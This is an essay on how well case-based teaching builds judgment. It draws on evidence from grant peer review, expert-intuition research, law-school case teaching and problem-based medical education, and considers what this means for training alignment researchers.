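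After discussion, the reviewers agreed more with others in their own panel, but not with reviewers in other panels. The unfiltered TASTE results look much the same. A class that discusses a case may likewise reach a consensus that an equally able class would not share. Teachers should therefore not take consensus after a discussion as a sign that students have learned to judge research.

In a 2018 follow-up, the same group estimated the reliability of individual NIH reviewers at zero. One of the investigators said in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave quite different scores for the same number of weaknesses. This resembles the disagreement over priorities in TASTE.

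The zero may understate how well reviewers agree, though, because all 25 applications eventually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that agreement looks worse when the items are similar. Two spectators will mostly agree about which of two marathon runners is faster if the runners come from anywhere in the field, but they will agree much less often if both runners finished in the top ten. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 across the full range of applications to two agencies.

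TASTE probably has the same problem. Models discarded most of the weaker proposals before the researchers saw any, and 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3. The researchers might agree far more often when comparing a good proposal with a hopeless one. That would make them better judges than the 53% suggests, but that ability would not help much with hard cases, where all the options are plausible.

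Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied a much larger sample of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, meaning that differences between applications explained only that share of the variation in scores. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises reliability. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good", the funders would need eight to fourteen reviewers per application. A panel that writes an answer key for cases may have to be about as large, and even then the key would only be a reliable record of what reviewers think.

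Choosing more specialized reviewers doesn't seem to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked subject experts disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the team had expected the experts to agree more. Stable habits such as being harsh or lenient accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. The team notes that very high agreement can be a bad sign, because reviewers who think alike may miss the same problems.

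Some funders see less disagreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European fellowship scheme, found very high agreement among reviewers, even before they met. High agreement would matter more if the projects reviewers favoured also produced the best research, but the evidence for that is weak. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found what its title states. Like the NIH reliability study, it covers only funded projects, because the others have no record to examine. Productivity is also a poor measure of quality, since a careful project that rules out a popular idea may yield a single paper.

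### When can researchers trust their intuition?

Most research decisions have no reliable record of outcomes, so another approach is to ask whether researchers have had the chance to develop good judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described what that takes. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. Despite their opposing views, they found that they largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition.

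They set two conditions. First, the surroundings must be regular enough that the signs an expert can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Surroundings can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. A poker player can make the best move and still lose, but good moves win more often over many hands. *Expertise*, a set of course notes on the paper, contrasts chess and poker with picking stocks, where prices should already reflect any public sign that a share will rise.

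Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling sure is not good evidence of being right. In TASTE, strong confidence after discussion went with higher agreement, so it helped predict which judgments other researchers would share. But researchers who have all read the same papers may be confident about the same mistakes.

The two conditions hold much better for some of alignment researchers' decisions than for others. When a training run fails, a researcher decides what to change, tries it and often sees the result within hours. The same faults also recur across projects. A researcher with a few years' practice probably has intuitions worth trusting about these failures, although newcomers will get less of that practice as AI agents take over more of the programming.

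Designing an experiment meets the first condition better than the second. Certain mistakes recur, such as counting how often a model agrees with users without checking whether it knows the right answer. But the results of a badly designed experiment can look convincing, and the researcher learns about a missing control only if somebody notices that it is missing and runs it. Cases could help a good deal here, because a teacher can choose experiments where someone later ran the missing control, and the learner can find out about it in minutes.

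Deciding which results to trust is similar. Small samples and repeated testing produce false findings in predictable ways, so there are patterns to learn. But a researcher who believes a false result may never find out unless somebody repeats the work. The answer key would have to come from results that others have since rechecked, and these may not be typical, because people are more likely to recheck famous or surprising findings.

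Choosing between proposals, which TASTE measures, is harder because feedback is slow and covers only the chosen project. It also isn't clear how regular the environment is, since a method that fails on one generation of models may work on the next. In a related field, specialists in language processing did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would give better results. Given Kahneman and Klein's conditions, one would expect roughly the weak agreement that Baig and colleagues found. Deciding whether to abandon a project has the same difficulty, because someone who stops never learns whether another month would have produced a result.

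Judging which dangers from future AI systems deserve attention meets neither condition, because those systems do not exist yet. Experienced researchers may still reason about these questions better than newcomers, since they know more of the arguments and objections. A teacher who puts such a question in a case can ask learners to lay out and criticize that reasoning, but has no good grounds for marking a learner wrong just for disagreeing with an expert's conclusion.

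## What did the case method achieve in law schools?

American law schools have taught with cases since Christopher Columbus Langdell introduced the method at Harvard in 1870, the year he became dean of its law school. Students read disputes that courts have already decided, and the teacher questions them about the decisions in class. Gurvich, Tully and colleagues write in *Reimagining Langdell's Legacy* (2023) that American legal education still largely follows the course he set. The method's long survival doesn't prove that it teaches well, since schools may also keep a method because it is familiar or cheap.

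### Why Langdell taught from cases

Before Langdell, law students learned from lectures and drill, including recitations in which they repeated what the textbook said, according to Harvard Magazine's *Making the Case* (2003). Langdell instead had his students read appellate opinions and work out the law for themselves by answering questions about them. An appellate court reviews a lower court's decision, and its opinion usually sets out the facts, the ruling and the judges' reasons.

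Langdell explained his reasons in the preface to his 1871 casebook on contracts, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Law School Casebook* reprints. He regarded law as a science with a fairly small number of principles, each of which had grown slowly through a series of decisions, sometimes over centuries. He believed a true lawyer could apply these principles easily and reliably to tangled human affairs. He thought the quickest and perhaps only effective way to learn to do this was to study the decisions in which the principles had developed.

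He also had practical aims. He wanted students to prepare for each class and to get more from attending than from reading alone for the same hours. A large class would all need the same library volumes at once, so he collected the opinions in a book, without commentary. He considered most reported cases "useless and worse than useless" for systematic study and kept only those that had contributed in some important way to a doctrine. Someone choosing cases for alignment researchers would find this rule hard to follow, since the field has few settled doctrines.

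Many students, colleagues and practising lawyers opposed Langdell's reforms, according to the historian Bruce Kimball. University law schools gradually adopted his model after 1890. By then, Langdell had also required applicants to hold a bachelor's degree, arranged the courses in a sequence and made students pass an examination every year to continue. If Harvard's graduates became better lawyers, the stricter admissions and examinations may be as good an explanation as the case method.

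### One opinion in class

In *Case Method*, Rakoff describes opening his contracts course at Harvard by calling on a first-year student to recite the facts of the first case in the book. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Liparota v. United States* can illustrate how such a class might continue. Federal law made it a crime to "knowingly" acquire food stamps in a way the statute or regulations did not authorize. Liparota, who co-owned a sandwich shop, bought stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the purchase was unauthorized.

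The teacher first asks a student to state the facts. The student should mention the discount, because it suggests that Liparota knew something was wrong, but can leave out what kind of restaurant he ran. This step trains the student to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, which requires a clear idea of the legal question.

Next, the teacher asks for the rule. A good answer is that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew his act was unauthorized when the law punishes people for knowingly doing something unauthorized and would otherwise catch a lot of innocent behaviour. "Nobody can be convicted without knowing the law" is too broad, because many criminal statutes require no such knowledge. "A restaurant owner must know that he may not buy food stamps" is too narrow to help with any other case. The student learns to generalize just far enough to explain the decision and guide the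 next one.

The teacher then changes a fact. Now a company ships acid without stating on the shipping papers that it is corrosive, and says it had never heard of the regulation requiring this. The student has to work out which facts the first decision depended on. If it depended only on the word "knowingly", the company should have a defence. If it also depended on how innocent the behaviour looked, the company may not have one, because anyone who handles dangerous acid should expect regulations.

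Finally, the teacher asks whether the rule still holds, and the student must choose an answer and defend it. The Supreme Court had faced this question in *United States v. International Minerals* (1971) and ruled against the company. One student might attribute the different results to the danger of acid, and another to differences in the wording of the two statutes. This step trains students to apply a rule to a new situation and to answer objections. Comparing the two decisions can also help them see what each depends on.

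Students have read the outcome before class, so for the first two steps an opinion is much like a worked example. The settled case becomes a hard one when the teacher changes a fact, because students must then decide it without knowing what a court would do.

James Barr Ames, Langdell's student and successor as dean, described much the same skills in 1900. He wanted students to pick out the relevant facts, distinguish cases that only look similar, and find real analogies between cases that look different. He hoped that mastering old problems would prepare them for new ones.

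How much practice students get depends on how the teacher responds to them. Elizabeth Mertz studied first-year classes at eight law schools, and the American Bar Foundation (2007) reports that professors used relatively little of what students said when asking the next question, and instead steered them towards particular features of the text. A student in such a class can learn what the professor looks for without finding out where their own reasoning would have led.

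### What the opinions leave out

The legal realists, a loose group of American scholars and lawyers, argued in the 1920s and 1930s that written rules explain only part of what courts do. One of them, the lawyer Jerome Frank, made the best-known attack on Langdell's method. In *Pourquoi pas une Ecole clinique de droit ?*, the French translation of his essay, Frank (1933) objected that students were studying opinions rather than cases. Judges write opinions after they have decided, and leave out many of the influences on the decision. William O. Douglas, later a Supreme Court justice, quoted Frank's description of an opinion as "a censored exposition, written by a judge", in a 1936 text published by the SEC, the American securities regulator.

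Frank argued that a practising lawyer mainly has to predict what a court will do about a particular client and persuade it to do what the client wants. Before a trial, the lawyer doesn't know which facts the other side will dispute, what the witnesses will say or whom the jury will believe. Earlier opinions are little help with any of this. Frank compared Langdell's students to horticulturists who study only cut flowers and dog breeders who see only stuffed dogs.

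He wanted students to read the complete records of cases, visit courts and work in a legal clinic run by the school. Many of their teachers would have at least five to ten years of varied practice. He would have kept some teaching from casebooks, because lawyers need to argue from precedent.

George Gardner, a Harvard law professor, replied the following year in *Why Not a Clinical Lawyer-School?* (1934). He estimated that the average Harvard student encountered the final judgments in about 6,000 real disputes. A lawyer handling three court cases a week would need forty years to see as many. Gardner doubted that such a student could remain wholly ignorant of the world, and he added that only an experiment could prove another method more effective.

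Frank also blamed the method on Langdell's character, portraying him as a recluse who had practised law mostly in a library. Kimball disputes this, citing records that show Langdell was a busy New York lawyer who argued prominent cases in the state's highest courts. Frank's objection to relying on judicial opinions is just as strong if Kimball is right. Gardner's 6,000 judgments give students variety, but reading judgments doesn't teach them to interview a client or decide which witness to call.

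Research papers have the same gap, as Steinhardt pointed out, so a course built only on papers would rarely show alignment researchers what someone knew when deciding what to do.

### What the Carnegie study found

*Educating Lawyers* (2007), from the Carnegie Foundation, which studies teaching, is the most influential modern assessment of the case method. The foundation's team did fieldwork at 16 American and Canadian law schools in 1999–2000, according to its *Legal Education Study*. The team was impressed by how quickly students learned to analyse legal problems. Inside Higher Ed's coverage of the release says that within months students could see both sides of an argument, sift facts and precedents, and use language precisely.

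Wegner, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, argues in *The Carnegie Foundation's Educating Lawyers* (2011) that the method succeeds because students practise the same routine until it becomes almost automatic. They also have to reason aloud, so the teacher can hear where their thinking goes wrong, help them, and gradually withdraw the help. Unlike many kinds of practical training, the method also works with large classes.

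The Carnegie team found two main weaknesses. Law schools gave students little practice in applying legal analysis to the complicated problems of real clients, and they did too little to develop ethical judgment. Students learned to count a detail as a "fact" only if it could support a legal claim. Classes usually treated the justice and social consequences of a decision as an afterthought. These weaknesses may come partly from the first step of the classroom exercise, in which students practise discarding legally irrelevant details, even ones that matter to a client.

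Wegner adds that students can become bored once they have mastered the technique, often after the first semester, and that the method has no obvious way to make later work more advanced. If so, a student may learn much less from their five-hundredth case than from their fiftieth, unless later cases require something new.

In a 2010 survey that Wegner cites, more than 40% of third-year students who responded felt unprepared to deal with clients' needs. This fits the criticism, but the survey measures confidence, and new lawyers might feel unprepared after any kind of course. The Carnegie findings felt familiar to Maxeiner (2007) because Josef Redlich's 1914 report for the same foundation had praised and criticized the method in similar ways. Observers nearly a century apart agreed, although the later team may have known the earlier report's conclusions.

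Neither report can show how much of the students' progress came from the case method. The Carnegie team watched students improve but did not compare them with similar students taught another way. Bright people who spend months reading law full-time would probably learn to analyse it under most methods. The experiment that Gardner called for would randomly assign similar students to cases or to an alternative, then test both groups on unfamiliar legal problems. Such controlled comparisons appear to be rare in law, so the evidence for Langdell's method is mostly observation and the judgment of people who learned that way. The Carnegie team also found that law schools had underdeveloped methods for assessing learning, which would make such comparisons harder.

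### Do trained lawyers resist political bias?

An experiment with practising lawyers and judges gives stronger evidence that professional judgment exists, whatever produces it. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether legal training and experience stop people from bending the law to suit their political values. They gave the same two legal problems to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public.

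In one problem, a group had left 400 large, refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the group was helping migrants cross the border illegally, and the others read that it was building a fence to keep them out. The second problem resembled *Liparota*. A police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre and said he hadn't known this was illegal. In one version the centre offered information on abortion services, and in the other it counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

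These details about the groups do not affect what the laws mean. If people who favour strict immigration control punish the migrants' helpers but excuse the fence builders, they are letting their values decide the case. Kahan and colleagues could therefore detect bias without knowing the correct verdict. But the test covers only one part of judgment, since someone who always found the defendant guilty would pass it.

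Kahan and colleagues used four questions about government and equality to measure participants' values. In the public sample, 77% of people who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility found a violation in the water problem when the containers were for migrants, but 41% did when they were for the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% found a violation in the migrant version and 74% in the fence-builder version.

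The average effect in the table is how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values.

| Group | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 points | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 points | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 points | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 points | −17 to 7 |

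The lawyers and judges showed no clear sign of political bias, and both groups differed significantly from the public. A small bias is still possible. The judges' results were about 20 times as likely with a true effect of zero as with one of 10 points, but only 2.7 times as likely as with one of 5 points. For the lawyers, zero and 5 points fit the results about equally well.

The professionals also agreed with each other more than the public did. The public split almost evenly on whether the police officer had broken the law, while large majorities of lawyers and judges decided that he had. Such agreement matters more in law than it would in research, because an interpretation that courts consistently adopt becomes the law.

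Kahan and colleagues explain the results with an idea from Karl Llewellyn, a legal realist who was more optimistic than Frank about how predictable courts are. Llewellyn thought that training and experience give lawyers a "situation sense", which lets them recognize the type of dispute and the facts that matter, much as chess masters recognize promising positions. Situation sense seems to have protected the lawyers and judges from political bias only when they were deciding legal questions. When asked how dangerous things such as climate change or legal marijuana are, they divided along political lines much as the public did.

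Resistance to political bias may also not extend to other biases. In experiments by Andrew Wistrich and colleagues, judges favoured sympathetic litigants, whatever the judges' own politics. Kahan and colleagues question whether this was bias, because some of the details that made litigants sympathetic were also legally relevant. In a medical marijuana case, for example, the statute required a serious or debilitating condition, and the sympathetic defendant had bone cancer while the other had occasional mild seizures.

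The law students' results are the most relevant for judging the case method but also the least clear. Their estimated bias was about half the public's, but the estimate is so uncertain that they may have been as biased as the public or not biased at all. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgment "certainly begins" to develop in law school, which is a stronger claim than their results support. An earlier study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci suggests that students lag behind judges. Political views influenced the students' rulings on whether courts should admit research about the death penalty, but not the judges' rulings.

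All the students Kahan and colleagues tested had completed at least one semester, so they had probably spent months on the kind of case teaching that impressed the Carnegie team. If case teaching alone protected people from political bias, one might expect the students' results to be closer to the lawyers'. This is a reason to suspect that practice matters too, although the students' results are too uncertain to settle the question.

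The lawyers and judges may also have differed from other people before law school. Intelligence alone probably doesn't explain their results, because Kahan and others had found that people better at careful reasoning are often more politically divided on contested issues. But people who care about applying rules consistently may be more likely to choose law, stay in it and become judges. The researchers tested each person once and had no comparison group of lawyers trained without cases, so they could not separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to test the same people before law school, after their first year and after several years of practice, and compare them with people who learned law by a different method.

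## Does problem-based learning make better doctors?

In problem-based learning, medical students are given a patient's problem before they have studied the science behind it, and they learn the science to deal with the problem. McMaster University in Canada began teaching this way in 1969, when its medical school admitted its first students, and more than a hundred medical schools have since adopted some version of the method. Researchers have compared it with traditional teaching many times, so medicine has the kind of evidence that law mostly lacks. Problem-based students are usually more satisfied and seem somewhat better at clinical work, but they know about as much as other students or slightly less. It is much less certain that they become better doctors.

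### A week at McMaster

Early in the week, five or six students met a tutor and received a clinical problem, such as a man who wakes up breathless at night and has swollen ankles. The students decided what they needed to learn and how to learn it. One might read about how the heart pumps, and another about how the kidneys control fluid. A few days later they met again, explained what they had found and debated conflicting evidence until they agreed. The tutor kept the discussion going but ideally did not act as an expert, and the school held few lectures.

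*Problem-based learning at McMaster's Michael G. DeGroote School of Medicine* (Sherbino, Norman and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to a handful of doctors, almost none of whom ever studied education. One had heard about Harvard Business School's case method from a friend. The McMaster problems had no answer key, so students could check their answers only against their group's consensus. That is a weak check, since discussion also made NIH grant reviewers agree more with others on their own panel, but it didn't make the panels agree more with each other.

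Groups could also miss what a problem was meant to teach. One problem described a middle-aged executive with occasional mild depression, and later gave her abnormal cholesterol result. The school intended it to teach how well diagnostic tests predict disease. One group became interested in whether doctors overdiagnose depression in women, and ignored the problem's last ten pages. The staff accepted this because they believed students were practising problem-solving, whatever the subject.

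Maastricht University in the Netherlands, which adopted the method soon afterwards, used problems to teach particular knowledge. For example, students had to explain why red blood cells swell or shrink depending on how salty the water around them is. McMaster eventually adopted this approach too, and Sherbino and colleagues now hold that problem-solving skill depends on experience with the particular kind of problem.

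For nearly 20 years, McMaster relied on students, their classmates and their tutors to judge progress from group work. These judgments missed serious gaps. In 1990, its students failed the first part of the Canadian licensing examination at five times the national rate. The next year, the school introduced a multiple-choice test every four months, and within a year its results were similar to other Canadian schools'. The quick recovery suggests that students could learn the material once they knew what they were missing, although practice with multiple-choice questions would also have raised their scores.

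Unlike in problem-based learning, students in case-based learning usually prepare the relevant material first and then apply it to a case. The teacher also intervenes more. Trullàs, Blay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Effectiveness of problem-based learning methodology in undergraduate medical education* that the teacher can correct and redirect the students. Zheng and Sun (2023) add that case-based students aim to solve the problem, while problem-based students mainly use it to work out what to learn.

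Learners in an alignment course could read about experimental controls and then choose one for a given experiment, or they could start with a puzzling result and work out for themselves why the experiment needed a control. Psychologists disagree about how much beginners learn with as little guidance as McMaster gave.

### Reviews from 1992 to 2003

Norman and Schmidt reviewed the evidence in 1992 and found no sign that problem-based learning improved general problem-solving skill. They concluded that students might learn less at first but remember more of it for up to several years.

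A year later, Vernon and Blake (1993) pooled the results of 35 studies from 19 institutions. Positive numbers in the table favour problem-based learning.

| Outcome | Average effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Students' opinion of their programme | +0.55 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Clinical performance | +0.28 | 0.16 to 0.40 |
| Tests of clinical knowledge | +0.08 | −0.05 to 0.21 |
| Other tests of factual knowledge | −0.09 | −0.24 to 0.06 |
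| First part of the US national board examination | −0.18 | −0.26 to −0.10 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average problem-based student did better than about 61% of other students in clinical performance, but better than 43% on the board examination, which tests basic science. The examination results differed so much between schools that Vernon and Blake doubted the average applied generally. They concluded that the evidence mostly favoured problem-based learning, though the largest effect by far was on students' opinions.

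Albanese and Mitchell also published a review in 1993. They saw a trend towards better clinical performance but considered it inconclusive, according to Sherbino and colleagues.

Colliver (2000), in *Effectiveness of problem-based learning curricula*, examined the 1993 reviews and later studies, and was not convinced that the method improved knowledge or clinical performance, at least not by enough to justify the resources it needs. A class of 100 in groups of six needs 17 tutors, while a lecture needs one teacher. Colliver and the earlier reviewers therefore disagreed partly about how large an improvement must be to matter. An effect of 0.28 might be worth having if it required no extra resources, but a school could perhaps gain as much by having the tutors supervise students with patients instead.

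Norman and Schmidt replied in *Effectiveness of problem-based learning curricula* (2000) that curriculum-level interventions are "doomed to fail". They wanted more research that tests specific theories of learning. A curriculum combines dozens of changes, and comparing two schools cannot show which changes helped or whether one cancelled out another. This is a fair objection to Colliver's conclusion, but it also weakens any claim that problem-based curricula have been shown to work.

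Dochy, Segers and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of problem-based learning*, pooled 43 studies from real classrooms in higher education. They found a clear gain in skills, and none of the studies reported a loss. The pooled effect on knowledge was negative, but two studies strongly influenced it. The knowledge gap appeared in the first two years and seemed to disappear later. Like Norman and Schmidt, Dochy and colleagues found that problem-based students learned slightly less but remembered more of what they had learned. Testing students only on the last day of a course would therefore make the method look worse than it is.

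### What graduates did at work

Koh and colleagues (2008) reviewed studies that compared practising doctors from problem-based and traditional programmes. They reported advantages in communication, awareness of legal and ethical issues, and coping with uncertainty. Coping with uncertainty would be particularly useful to researchers. But Koh and colleagues graded the evidence by the quality of the studies and how often a result recurred, so they could rate the evidence as strong even when the advantage was tiny. Sherbino and colleagues read the same review as showing that doctors' self-ratings favoured problem-based learning, but that their supervisors' ratings did not support this.

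*Effect of a community oriented problem based learning curriculum* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2005) used insurance records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, to follow 751 family doctors in Quebec for their first four to seven years of practice. Sherbrooke University had switched to problem-based learning in 1987, so the researchers could compare its last three traditional classes with the first class after the switch. Three other medical schools in the province kept their traditional curricula, so their graduates should also have improved if medical practice had simply improved everywhere.

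Before the switch to problem-based learning, Sherbrooke's graduates referred 158 of every 1,000 eligible women for breast screening each year. The next class referred about 55 more per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 11 to 99. Its doctors provided or arranged 3.3 percentage points more of their patients' care. Compared with earlier graduates, they shifted from drugs that only relieve symptoms towards drugs for specific diseases, which other research has linked to better diagnosis. They prescribed unsafe drugs to older patients no more often than earlier graduates had, although critics had worried that problem-based students would have gaps in their medical knowledge.

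This is some of the best evidence that a change in teaching affected patients, but problem-based learning may not have been the cause. The new curriculum also added 16 weeks of clinical experience in the community and a 12-week course in clinical reasoning. Either could explain why graduates screened more patients or diagnosed better. Only one class had studied under the new curriculum. The other three schools also improved, though usually by a third to a half as much. When Tamblyn and colleagues compared Sherbrooke's improvement directly with that of the other schools, using the more cautious of two methods, many of the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

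### Newer reviews

Zheng and Sun pooled nine trials in surgical education. Students taught with problem-based learning scored higher on clinical competence, with an effect size of 0.81, but the confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.49, so the true average effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large. They scored lower on theoretical knowledge, with an effect size of −0.19, but the interval included zero.

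*The effectiveness of problem-based learning (PBL) in enhancing critical thinking skills* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the method significantly improves critical thinking, which is closer to research judgment than surgical skill is. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because only one of the 11 studies covered clinical medicine, while seven covered nursing, and only three assigned students at random. Five used questionnaires about students' disposition to think critically, not their ability to do so.

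Su and colleagues pooled eight of the studies and estimated the advantage of problem-based learning at 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.77. As an effect size, 0.98 would be very large, putting the average problem-based student ahead of about 84% of the others. But Su and colleagues call it a mean difference, and the studies used tests with different scales, so it is unclear what one point represents. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for about 93% of the variation in their results. In a second analysis, students' scores rose by 1.43 after problem-based learning, but there was no comparison group, so some of the rise may reflect ordinary progress. That analysis also counted one group of students three times, once for each year of their course.

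In *Evaluating the outcomes of problem-based learning in postgraduate medical education*, Mensour, Tran and colleagues (2025) found 21 studies of qualified doctors still in training, but could pool test scores from only three, with 184 trainees in total. Scores under problem-based and ordinary teaching differed by 0.13 percentage points, with an interval from about 7 points in favour of one to about 7 points in favour of the other. In six studies, trainees reported that their behaviour had improved, for example in teamwork or in how they looked for information, but nobody checked these reports against what the trainees did.

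Alignment researchers are more like these trainees than like first-year medical students, because most already have a degree and some experience. The postgraduate evidence would therefore be the most useful for planning a course, but there is very little of it.

### Why do the results differ?

In many studies, the two groups of students probably differed before the teaching began. Some problem-based schools selected applicants for particular personal qualities, so their graduates may have been more caring or communicative from the start. In one of the nine surgical trials, students chose their own group. Random assignment would solve this problem, but only 16 of the 124 publications that Trullàs and colleagues collected used it, and 66 had no comparison group.

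Researchers also measured different things. A multiple-choice exam rewards students who have covered the whole syllabus, whereas an examiner watching a student question a patient may reward confidence and practice at talking. Other formats, such as the script concordance test, compare students' reasoning with that of a panel of doctors. Problem-based learning could easily improve results on one kind of test and not on another.

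Studies also differed in what they compared problem-based learning with. Most of those that Su and colleagues pooled compared it with lectures. They mention a 2022 review of first-year medical students by Manuaba and colleagues, which found no significant gain in critical thinking. The ordinary teaching in that review included tutorials and discussions. Perhaps discussion of any kind helps, and starting from a problem adds little.

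Most studies took place at a single school, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people teaching it. Students in Trullàs and colleagues' review complained of unclear goals, badly run sessions and inexperienced tutors. An enthusiastic team that designed its own course may avoid these problems and get good results that other schools cannot repeat.

Small studies are also more likely to exaggerate an effect if journals prefer positive results. Suppose problem-based learning made no difference, and many teams tested it on 121 students each, the median for the randomized studies in Trullàs and colleagues' review. With about 60 students per group, a difference would have to be at least 0.36 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals published only the trials that significantly favored problem-based learning, every published effect would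 be at least that large, which is more than Vernon and Blake's estimate for clinical performance.

Real journals are less selective than this, but Zheng and Sun did find signs of publication bias in the results for student satisfaction. They also give the effect on satisfaction as 2.13 in their abstract but 0.92 in their results. Su and colleagues detected no significant bias, but tests on only nine results can easily miss it.

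These weaknesses help explain why reviewers reach such different conclusions. Of the 71 publications on learning that Trullàs and colleagues examined, 49 reported that problem-based learning was better, 19 found no difference and three found it worse. This count clearly favors the method, but it gives a small study with no random assignment the same weight as a large trial, and it omits any studies that researchers never published.

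### Adding structure to a case

Silvia Mamede and colleagues have studied structured reflection, also called deliberate reflection, which is a much smaller change than a new curriculum. A trainee reads a case, writes down a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and the findings that would be expected if it were right but are missing. The trainee then does the same for each alternative diagnosis before making a final choice.

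Suppose a woman has a sudden, sharp pain in her chest two days after a long flight. A student first suspects a blood clot in the lung. The flight and the sudden pain support this, but her oxygen level is normal and she doesn't have the fast heartbeat the student might have expected. The student then considers inflammation of the sac around the heart, which fits the woman's recent cold and the fact that the pain eases when she leans forward. A student who stopped at the first idea might never have asked whether leaning forward helped.

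According to *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients*, Mamede and colleagues reason that doctors often diagnose quickly by intuition, and that reflection slows their thinking enough for them to catch mistakes. Researchers first tried the procedure to reduce doctors' errors and later to teach students. Comparing possible diagnoses should help students build a mental picture of each disease, which they can use when they see it again. *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning* reports that experiments with medical students have supported this idea.

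Other experiments have found no benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students in their fourth or fifth year diagnose fictional patients. Some relied on first impressions, while others used a short or long form of guided reflection. Guided reflection did not make diagnoses more accurate, although Lambe and colleagues acknowledge that recent studies had found significant improvements.

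These results don't necessarily conflict. Lambe and colleagues tested whether reflection improves the diagnosis a student is making now, while the teaching experiments tested what students learn for later cases. Reflection can improve the current diagnosis only if the student already knows enough to think of the right one. But a student who gets a case wrong may still learn from it which findings distinguish two diseases.

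Knowing the procedure also doesn't mean people will use it. In an experiment with 56 residents, *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, one group learned the procedure by explaining it on video. Of the 17 videos the researchers analysed, 11 described it perfectly. Yet when this group later diagnosed new cases, their accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's. They also argued against their own ideas no more often than the control group when thinking aloud. A teacher who wants learners to weigh the evidence may have to build the procedure's steps into every case, at least at first.

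The difficulty of the cases also matters. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* describes an experiment with pictures of skin conditions. The researchers first tried the pictures out on residents and students. They replaced two conditions that could not have shown whether reflection helped, one that no student could identify and another that every student got right.

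The same structure would fit a case about a language model that often agrees with users who are wrong. A learner could list the evidence for and against two explanations, that the model defers to users and that it doesn't know the right answers. Looking for missing evidence should lead the learner to notice that nobody has asked the model the same questions without including a user's opinion.

### Which outcomes moved?

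Problem-based learning has had little effect on examination results. Sherbino and colleagues cite a study by Hecker and Violato of graduates from 116 North American medical schools over 11 years, in which a problem-based curriculum accounted for about 1% of the variation in licensing scores. If half the students had attended problem-based schools, even 1% would correspond to an effect size of about 0.2, similar in size to the deficit Vernon and Blake found on the board examination.

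Problem-based learning has not clearly improved general problem-solving skill either, and that skill is the outcome closest to Nanda's broad idea of research taste. McMaster's founders also hoped that practice on one kind of problem would help with others, but their successors largely gave up that hope. People designing an alignment course should probably not expect cases about choosing controls to make students better at choosing problems.

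The evidence on clinical skill is more encouraging, because the pooled results in the reviews consistently favour problem-based learning. The size of the gain is uncertain, and some of it may come from selection or from examiners who knew how the students had learned. Still, clinical work resembles research judgment more than a multiple-choice exam does, since doctors, like researchers, have to decide what to do with incomplete information.

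Of the outcomes studied, satisfaction has changed the most. Of the 60 publications in Trullàs and colleagues' review that measured it, 51 found that students generally liked problem-based learning. *Job requirements compared to medical school education* cites a survey of 1,159 Dutch graduates in which 83% of those from problem-based schools were satisfied with their communication training, compared with 41% of the others. But satisfaction is a poor guide to what people have learned. Mensour and colleagues discuss a randomized trial by Smits and colleagues in which 118 doctors training in occupational medicine learned either from problems or from lectures. The problem-based group was less satisfied but scored higher on measures of job performance.

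## Should learners study solved problems or solve them?

McMaster's medical students encountered each problem before learning how to deal with it. Researchers in mathematics, science and engineering education have tested the opposite approach, in which beginners study worked examples, which are problems presented with their full solutions. Beginners tend to learn more from studying worked examples than from attempting the same problems unaided, but this advantage shrinks as they gain knowledge and can reverse.

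### One beam, taught two ways

Suppose a 6-metre beam rests on a support at each end and carries a load of 12 kilonewtons (kN) 2 metres from the left end. If we ignore the beam's weight, how much force must each support provide?

A student who gets this as a problem may know that the upward forces must add up to the load, and that the turning effects about any point (each force multiplied by its distance from that point) must cancel out. The student writes that the two forces add up to 12 kN, then gets stuck because that equation has two unknowns. Taking turning effects about the middle of the beam gives another equation, but it contains both unknowns too. The student may well reach the answer eventually, while trying to keep track of the question, the unknown forces, several distances and whatever has already failed.

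A worked example would give the same question followed by these steps:

1. Take turning effects about the left support. The force there acts at zero distance, so it drops out.
2. The load's turning effect is 12 × 2 = 24. The right support is 6 metres away, so it must provide 24 / 6 = 4 kN.
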